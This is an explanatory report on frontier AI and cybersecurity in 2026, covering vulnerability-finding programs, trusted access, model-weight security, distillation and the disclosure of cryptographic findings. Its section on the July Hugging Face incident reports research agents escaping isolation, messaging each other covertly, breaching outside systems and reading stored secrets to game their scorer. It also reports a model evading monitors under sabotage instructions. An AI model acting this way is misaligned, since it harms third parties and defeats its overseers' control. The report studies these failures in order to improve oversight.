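By 22 May 2026, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that one partner, Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. It also reports that another, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

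Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects provides better evidence, because other people checked the results. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587, or about 91 per cent, were real, but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. The model was therefore good at finding flaws but much less reliable at judging their severity. One confirmed flaw, in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake banking website.

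Fixing the flaws went more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and they had fixed 75 of them. That count was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced fixes. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average.

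Companies fixing their own code worked faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities without needing Mythos Preview or a volunteer's help.

### The case for putting defenders first

The case for trusted access in cybersecurity depends on three premises: defenders get the capability earlier, they can act on it in time, and attackers can't soon get it elsewhere.

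Restricted access gave the chosen defenders a head start. Glasswing's original partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Anthropic released any model of its class to the public. Partners that joined in June got a shorter head start, because rival developers had been working towards the same abilities since April.

The second premise is true of some defenders. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that by November large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in single updates. Linux kernel maintainers alone fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This suggests that finding flaws early can help.

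#### When attackers catch up

Open-weight models provide the clearest test of the third premise. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that the best of them, GLM-5.3, performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that lag held, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026, and an equivalent of Astra in March or April 2027.

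Other estimates are similar. A study by Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict how soon open models would reproduce the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

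The lag also varies with the task. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both on the exploit-writing tasks of ExploitBench. CAISI judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The hardest skills, which trusted access is meant to restrict, seem to spread last.

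Attackers who use an open-weight model face few other obstacles. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with two older Claude models. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the same money.

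Attackers can also buy access to closed models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes a November report in which the National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining hacking software, some of it originally built for authorised testing, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers give customers immediate access to closed models. Someone who buys ordinary access still has to get past the model's safeguards, but access resold from a vetted account would come with fewer of them.

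However, the Centre also found that attackers were using old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen. Restricting Mythos or Astra does little to stop these attacks, because the attackers don't need such models. Lawfare, which covers law and security, accepts critics' point that open models are already very useful for organising attacks, but adds that an evaluation found one of them, Kimi 2.5, weaker than closed models at finding and exploiting flaws.

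The third premise therefore fails for ordinary hacking, but for the most advanced kind it holds for several months. Trusted access is still worth having if defenders can use those months.

#### A hospital and a utility

Suppose a supplier gets a new model on day 0, uses it to find a serious flaw in its product on day 30, and publishes a fix on day 44. If Epoch AI's estimate holds, an open-weight model that can find the same flaw arrives between day 180 and day 210. The table uses invented installation times for three of the supplier's customers.

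| Equipment | Fix installed | Compared with the open-weight model's arrival | Time between fix and installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital office computers, updated monthly | Day 74 | 106 to 136 days early | 30 days |
| Hospital scanner that needs certification and testing after any change | Day 224 | 14 to 44 days late | 180 days |
| Utility controller, updated only at a yearly shutdown | Day 409 | 199 to 229 days late | 365 days |

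The head start protects the office computers from attackers who would find the flaw with the open-weight model. It nearly protects the scanner, but the controller remains vulnerable for more than six months after the open-weight model is released.

The last column shows a further danger, because attackers can learn about a flaw by studying its fix. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Open-weight models can do similar work. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. For the scanner and the controller, the danger could therefore begin on day 44, more than four months before an open-weight model could find the flaw unaided.

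Early access gives the supplier time to write the fix, but it doesn't help a hospital install it sooner. A hospital that can't update a scanner quickly can disconnect it from the internet and watch the surrounding network for intruders. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in December to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours. Only the first is realistic for equipment like the scanner.

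### Small defenders and allied states

Critics object that trusted access favours large organisations in powerful countries. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, so it reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic replies that a few partners can protect many others. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw in its software, a small clinic that uses the software benefits without access to Mythos. This works for shared software, but not for mistakes in the clinic's own systems, such as an old password that nobody changed. Attackers were exploiting such weaknesses in the autumn of 2026. A clinic can look for them with a public model if someone on its staff knows how.

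The August 2026 open letter on cyber defence addressed this shortage of skills and money. In it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They said frontier developers should give defenders access to their most capable models during major incidents, along with funding, training and practical help, especially for operators of critical infrastructure. But Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the signatories set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

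Those measures would move trusted access closer to full differential access, since a vetted hospital with no security staff gains little from a model that finds many flaws. Developers would also need to approve organisations such as utilities in advance, because a utility that has to apply, prove its identity and secure its accounts during an attack will probably get the model too late.

Hospitals and banks in allied states run much of the same software as American ones and benefit from the same fixes. But these states' access to the models depends on a company that may have to obey an order from Washington, as the June shutdown showed. Neither Anthropic's expansion to more than 15 countries nor OpenAI's willingness to accept applications from governments guarantees that access will continue. An ally that wants guaranteed access needs either a binding agreement or a model it can run itself,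 most easily an open-weight one.

### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting an organisation doesn't vet all its employees. One of them might misuse the model, or a criminal might steal an employee's login. OpenAI reduces these risks with login requirements and restrictions on users, projects and internet addresses, and records of use can help investigators find the culprit. But an employee who attacks an outside target from an approved project during working hours will look much like a colleague doing authorised tests.

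Widening access to help small defenders increases the risk that an approved user will misuse the model. Suppose one approved user in 5,000 would do so. If 200 organisations have 50 users each, two people are likely to misuse it. If 200,000 organisations have five users each, the number rises to 200, and many of them will work without supervision. A developer can safely admit more people only if it gives most of them less capability, for example by letting a small utility scan its own code but not attack live systems.

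### Who should choose the winners

Under both Glasswing and Daybreak, a private company decides who gets an advantage in security, and its choices have commercial effects. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing launch partners and also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, compete with security companies that were not invited. The selection may still have been sensible, since these partners protect a very large number of customers, but a rejected competitor has no independent body to appeal to.

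Shevlane replied to this objection that a developer can control the technology without choosing its users. The developer could let someone else decide who gets access, or governments could regulate those decisions.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access. The first, for learning, offers deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, requires identity checks and monitoring that increase with a model's capability. The third is for the most powerful systems. Only vetted organisations could use these, the developer would record all use and could withdraw access, and nobody could publish the weights.

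A model's tier depends on what it can do, how independently it acts, how much harm it could cause in its intended field, and its declared use and safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any of these four factors indicates, so a developer couldn't put a powerful hacking model in the first tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access.

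An independent body would have less reason than a developer to favour its own business partners. It could also publish its criteria and give rejected applicants a hearing. However, it would probably work more slowly, which matters because the advantage may last only six or seven months. A national body might also put its own country's companies first.

A national body also could not control models from abroad. For access across borders, Toh and Jain want a standards organisation like the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical rules. Countries and companies follow those rules because their networks would otherwise fail to connect. A developer that ignored the access tiers and published a powerful model's weights would face no such penalty, and attackers anywhere could download them.

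## Securing models inside the developer

Classifiers, account bans and vetting do not stop someone who has stolen the weights. Running a stolen copy is also far cheaper than building a model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running it. Limits on customers also cannot prevent harm from a model that has no customers yet, such as the one behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

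### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to the strongest attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, commercial security tools |
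| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights stored only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption during use, four independent layers |
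| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The levels rank attackers by their resources, so the level an insider falls under depends on how much support they have. An angry engineer copying files alone is an SL3 threat. If a foreign intelligence service gives that engineer tools, money and instructions, the company probably needs SL4 or SL5 to stop the theft.

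Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. If a company encrypts its main copy of the weights but leaves a forgotten copy on an ordinary server, a thief only has to break into that server.

### What companies have promised

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3 at the time. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is still too low to stop a capable state. Both are outside judgements rather than audits.

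Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions SL4 only in its industry-wide recommendations, which call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or that could dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic itself promises to maintain at least its existing ASL-3 protections and do ambitious security research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because a developer that slowed down alone could fall behind.

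In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's own recommendations imply that a developer in that position would probably need security close to SL4, but the company has not promised to reach that level.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a July 2027 target for completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The company redacts parts of the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has met the target.

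In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, it announced isolated testing, restricted network access and better encryption of the weights. It did not say which attackers these controls were meant to withstand. If it had cited a RAND security level, outsiders would have had a standard for judging the controls.

### Keeping the weights in

The simplest way to reduce the risk of theft is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface can ease the disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without being able to copy the weights.

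Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, and each copy is another target. Encryption makes a stolen checkpoint useless without the key. But an ordinary chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and an intruder might copy them at that moment. Confidential computing protects the weights inside special hardware while the model runs. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, though it was not yet ready for full-scale use.

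Frontier models are also so large that they are slow to steal if the developer limits how fast data can leave its network. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes. A thief limited to one megabyte per second would need about 32 days to copy it, which gives the security team time to notice. But if a thousand servers each allowed that rate, the thief could copy it in 47 minutes, so the limit has to apply to the whole network. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

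Two-person approval means that nobody can copy the weights or switch off a security control alone. It protects against a single bribed employee, unless the second person approves requests without reading them. Staff vetting, through background checks and insider-threat programmes, is meant to identify such employees earlier. At SL4, RAND adds investor vetting and occasional tests of employees' integrity.

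AI agents now work alongside staff at AI developers, often with access to code and credentials. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all critical AI development and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. These records could be valuable to a thief, so the developer has to protect them too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had removed many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolated environments to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the damage.

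The isolation failed because the test environments shared an internal service that could reach the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately exploited weaknesses in the service to leave messages for one another and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

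*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to examine the main week of the incident. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving the problems. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring system worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to evade, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

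#### What OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about related activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, and testing resumed before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing.

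Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July and disclosed its role a day later (OpenAI, 2026). It then took the research model out of use and encrypted it.

Training had probably made the behaviour more likely. In an earlier run, agents increasingly probed their environment for shortcuts, and some earned rewards by doing so. The test then gave them a long time to work on tasks that might have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

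Some agents wrote that the activity was unethical and withdrew, but hundreds of others continued. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. It is therefore not enough for most copies of a model to behave well if a few can recruit the rest.

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing before release.

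### OpenAI's new monitoring

OpenAI had been monitoring many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the break-in. Its new system checks every token a monitored model produces. Simple classifiers scan the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning they can read.

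OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks.

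For Astra, the requirement covers all use with tools, including everyday work inside the company. For other models, it covers only reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, and only if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI therefore still has to judge a model's ability correctly to know whether the requirement applies, and it got that judgement wrong before the July incident.

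According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in if staff had acted on the alert. But OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this result probably overstates how well they would catch an unfamiliar attack. Astra has also evaded internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage.

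In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. Tests of a model's full ability can't rely on this protection, so they need the strongest containment.

#### The training pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work before resuming it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend monitoring.

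OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, pending more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. The run was still on hold on 26 August. These steps were a sacrifice for a company competing with rivals, but OpenAI took them only after another company had suffered a break-in.

### Two cases from October 2026

TechSpot reported that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the engineer later pleaded not guilty.

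If the accusation is true, the engineer went after something that encryption and network limits don't protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that someone can give away a valuable research idea by talking briefly or letting another person see a screen. A rival might use such an idea to build a better model without stealing anything as large as a weights file. Vetting can reduce this risk, but an employee who passed a check when hired may change later. Companies also need to search sensitive rooms for devices and share secrets only with the people who need them.

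In the second case, according to eSecurity Planet, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

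Anthropic's account suggests that the separation between its business systems and its models held. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the weights could have withstood a direct attack. Salary records and private messages could also help a spy choose an employee to bribe or deceive.

A supplier had caused a more serious lapse in April. An unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Project Glasswing began, using access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The group could use the model but was not reported to have copied the weights. Under RAND's SL3 standard, suppliers should be as secure as the company itself, and Anthropic did not meet that requirement.

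### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's ability without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, the competitor sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include worked solutions or the steps of a long task, the new model can learn how to approach similar problems. The competitor does not get the original weights, and the new model may not refuse the requests that the original refuses.

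Companies often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters, one unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors.

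The two sides are partly arguing about different questions. Distillation can be a standard technique and still break a supplier's terms, especially if the customer uses false accounts to avoid detection. How much it has helped Chinese developers is harder to settle, because outsiders rarely know what data a company used for training or how well its model would have performed without it.

Developers can limit how many requests each account makes, but someone trying to copy a model can open more accounts. A million requests spread over 1,000 accounts for a month is about 33 per account per day, which looks like ordinary use. Developers therefore need to look for accounts that ask related questions, share payment details or follow the same schedule. They can also verify large customers, withhold the model's detailed reasoning and share warning signs with one another. Anthropic used a milder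 measure with Fable 5, sending suspected distillation requests to a weaker model.

None of these measures will stop distillation completely, since a developer that sells useful answers can't prevent every customer from training a model on them. But a competitor can copy only the abilities that appear in the answers it can get. If the public version refuses to write advanced exploits, that ability is harder to distil than ordinary programming skill. A stolen trusted-access account would be much more useful to the competitor, which gives developers another reason to check what vetted users do after approval.

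### Minimum measures for internal models

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes four measures for developers whose AI agents do much of their research. The paper draws on a workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and government, and its contributors include researchers at Chinese universities.

- Developers should understand how they train and test their models and why they believe them safe, even when AI does most of the work.
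- They should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
- They should quickly tell their home government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research.
- They should protect critical software, including weights, from theft by outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves.

The first two measures should be in place by the time agents automate most research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. The other two become necessary once agents could quickly improve AI to the point where it could cause a catastrophe, with little human help and a limited increase in computing power.

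The July incident is a good test of the second measure. Hundreds of agents used days of computing time on an unauthorised project, and OpenAI didn't understand what was happening until it was over. The proposal has less detail on how to prevent such failures. Words like "robust" and "thoroughly" are vague enough that a company could decide it has already done enough, so the measures would need specific tests before a regulator could enforce them.

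A developer also has to know which models it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a full inventory that includes helpful-only versions and models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. A small team may create such a model for one experiment and never test it against a capability threshold, even though it would be more dangerous than the public version if stolen. Outside tests of internal models could catch some of these omissions.

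### The cost of the highest levels

The main objection to stronger security is that it slows research. At SL4, developers have to give up convenient software, restrict collaboration and replace trusted programs with special hardware. SL5 would also require them to rethink how they build data centres. OpenAI acknowledged that its emergency controls in July came "at the cost of research velocity". If only careful developers accept this slowdown, less careful ones may move ahead.

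Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes an attempt to measure the cost of extreme security by building a small prototype of its research systems with isolated networks and other protections. In May 2026, the company postponed part of the project to focus on more immediate improvements, and doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built the prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But it had done little on the physical security to go with it, so the experiment doesn't yet show what the whole system would cost.

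Companies probably can't reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the top level, alone. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Governments know about attack methods that companies have never seen. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for requirements that preserve as much productivity as possible.

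Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. There is no good public evidence to settle the disagreement, since a successful theft may go unnoticed for years. Weak security can also slow research, as OpenAI's two-week pause and delayed training run showed.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that developers first apply the strongest controls to internal models that are riskier than anything they have released, and use a less restrictive environment for the rest. Fewer researchers would then have to work under the strictest rules, and the company could learn which controls are worth extending to other models. For this to work, the developer must identify its dangerous models early and keep the two environments separate, so that an agent in the ordinary one can't reach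 the weights in the stricter one.

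## Handling dangerous discoveries made by models

A developer that guards its weights and vets its customers may still hold a dangerous result that its model has produced. A method for breaking a cipher may fit in a few pages, and anyone who has those pages can use the method without the model. Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme, for example, would still work if Anthropic deleted every copy of the model. Limits on how fast data can leave a network would slow the theft of a huge weights file, but not of a short document.

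Keeping a dangerous discovery secret doesn't restrict the capability, because someone with a similar model may find the same thing. Developers therefore need rules for discoveries as well as for models, covering whom to tell, in what order, and how much to publish.

### Coordinated disclosure

The usual procedure for software flaws is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to whoever maintains the software, and the maintainer confirms it, then writes and releases a fix. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out or an agreed deadline, often 90 days, has passed. Secrecy at the start keeps the flaw from attackers, and the deadline stops a maintainer from ignoring the report. Publication tells users how urgently they need the fix and helps other researchers look for similar mistakes.

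Reporting software flaws to maintainers works if they can keep up with the reports and attackers don't find the same flaws before they are fixed. AI makes both conditions less likely to hold. Some open-source maintainers have already asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't keep up.

Suppose a project can fix 10 flaws a week but receives reports of 30. After 13 weeks, 260 flaws are waiting, and clearing them would take another 26 weeks even if no more arrived. A finder who kept to a 90-day disclosure deadline would publish flaws that nobody had fixed.

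Extending the deadline increases the risk that someone else will find the flaw in the meantime. If the chance of that is 2 per cent each week, it is 23 per cent over 13 weeks. If better models raise the weekly chance to 10 per cent, the 13-week chance becomes 75 per cent. Finders can help by sending fewer and better reports, with the flaw confirmed, its severity checked and a tested fix attached.

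### The PHP emergency

The Next Web reported that on 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. An estimated 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a programming language. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation.

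Coordinated disclosure partly worked in this case, since fixes were available before any known wave of attacks. Five days without such a wave is too short a time to tell whether quick patching prevented one. The leak was the weak point, because once attackers know that a named program has a serious flaw, they can use a model to search it thoroughly. Even a vague rumour is therefore more useful to them than it used to be. This favours telling fewer people at first and having the fix ready before telling others.

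### Why ciphers are harder to repair

PHP's developers could remove the flaws by changing their code. But when the weakness is in a cipher's mathematics, even a perfect implementation is vulnerable, and the only full remedy is to use a different cipher.

The danger is greatest in public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate securely without having shared a secret beforehand. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse without the secret key. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust them because decades of effort have produced no fast solution. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI-powered mathematics might break such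 assumptions. Ciphers like AES, for which both sides already share a key, don't need to be built on a mathematical problem of this kind, so their designers can scramble data more freely and leave an attacker less structure to exploit.

Newer public-key methods, known as post-quantum cryptography, can replace the current ones. They rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers, but both ends of a connection have to support them. A browser company can update millions of users in days, whereas a bank card or an industrial controller may need new hardware.

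Migration also can't protect messages that someone has already intercepted. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December advisory in which the NSA warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. If a spy copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2025, changing the cipher in 2027 would not protect them. Early warning therefore matters more for a cipher than for a program, and publishing the method too soon can do harm that a later fix can't reverse.

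### The attacks that Anthropic published

Anthropic's two results from July 2026 were safe to publish because nobody used either target. One target, HAWK, was a candidate in a NIST competition for new digital signature schemes. A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it.

HAWK's security depends on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattices have hidden symmetries, much as a square grid looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of symmetry efficiently would permit an attack, but they had not established whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Anthropic reports that two of the model's agents investigated the idea. One rejected it as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and both accepted the attack after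 exchanging messages.

On a hypothetical computer that did a billion steps a second, exploiting the symmetry would cut the expected time to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from about 585 years to under five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But HAWK's designers would have to double its key size to restore the intended level of security, and small keys were much of its appeal.

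The second result was the faster attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES. Cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds use a large table of calculations made in advance. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview found a kind of fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the value. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model found other savings to compensate.

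The attack is still useless in practice. Even at a trillion messages a second, the victim would take more than a trillion years to encrypt the chosen messages the attacker needs.

The AES attack was harder to check than the HAWK attack. A tester can run the HAWK attack from start to finish and see whether it recovers the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in a method that the model had found in a week. Anthropic expects such checking to become a bottleneck in cryptography, as it already has for software flaws.

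Anthropic disclosed the attack to HAWK's designers in June and announced it on NIST's public mailing list in July. It also sent advance copies of its research to US government and industry partners. It published papers on both attacks, demonstration code for the HAWK attack, and a record of the model's reasoning at the key step of the AES work. NIST holds its competition in public so that weak candidates fail before anyone depends on them. An earlier candidate, SIKE, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

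In the same post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world effects. It called on academia, government and industry to work out an answer.

### The findings that two companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide for themselves how to handle such a discovery before that discussion was settled. On 5 December, they described weaknesses that had "always existed" in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. They wrote that the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

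The two companies made these commitments:

- They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.
- They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- They are strengthening the safeguards on their models, including those used only inside the companies, so that the models don't help anyone devise attacks on ciphers in common use.
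- They will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and will finish critical systems first.

Only the last of these has a date. The companies did not say how long they would withhold the methods, how many people could see them, or which outsiders would check the new safeguards. The safeguards will probably also affect honest cryptographers, who try to break widely used ciphers as part of their work.

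The best outside confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. In *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid and agreed that it posed no immediate threat.

Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. Tsai records that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince had been briefed, so his advice is a strong hint, but neither the companies nor the government has confirmed it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, adds that outsiders can't tell whether the findings break any standard completely or only weaken the assumptions behind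 it.

This silence caused problems. Johnson describes increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price after the government's warning. A government that tells organisations to migrate now without saying what is wrong is asking them to spend money on trust, and some will wait for better evidence.

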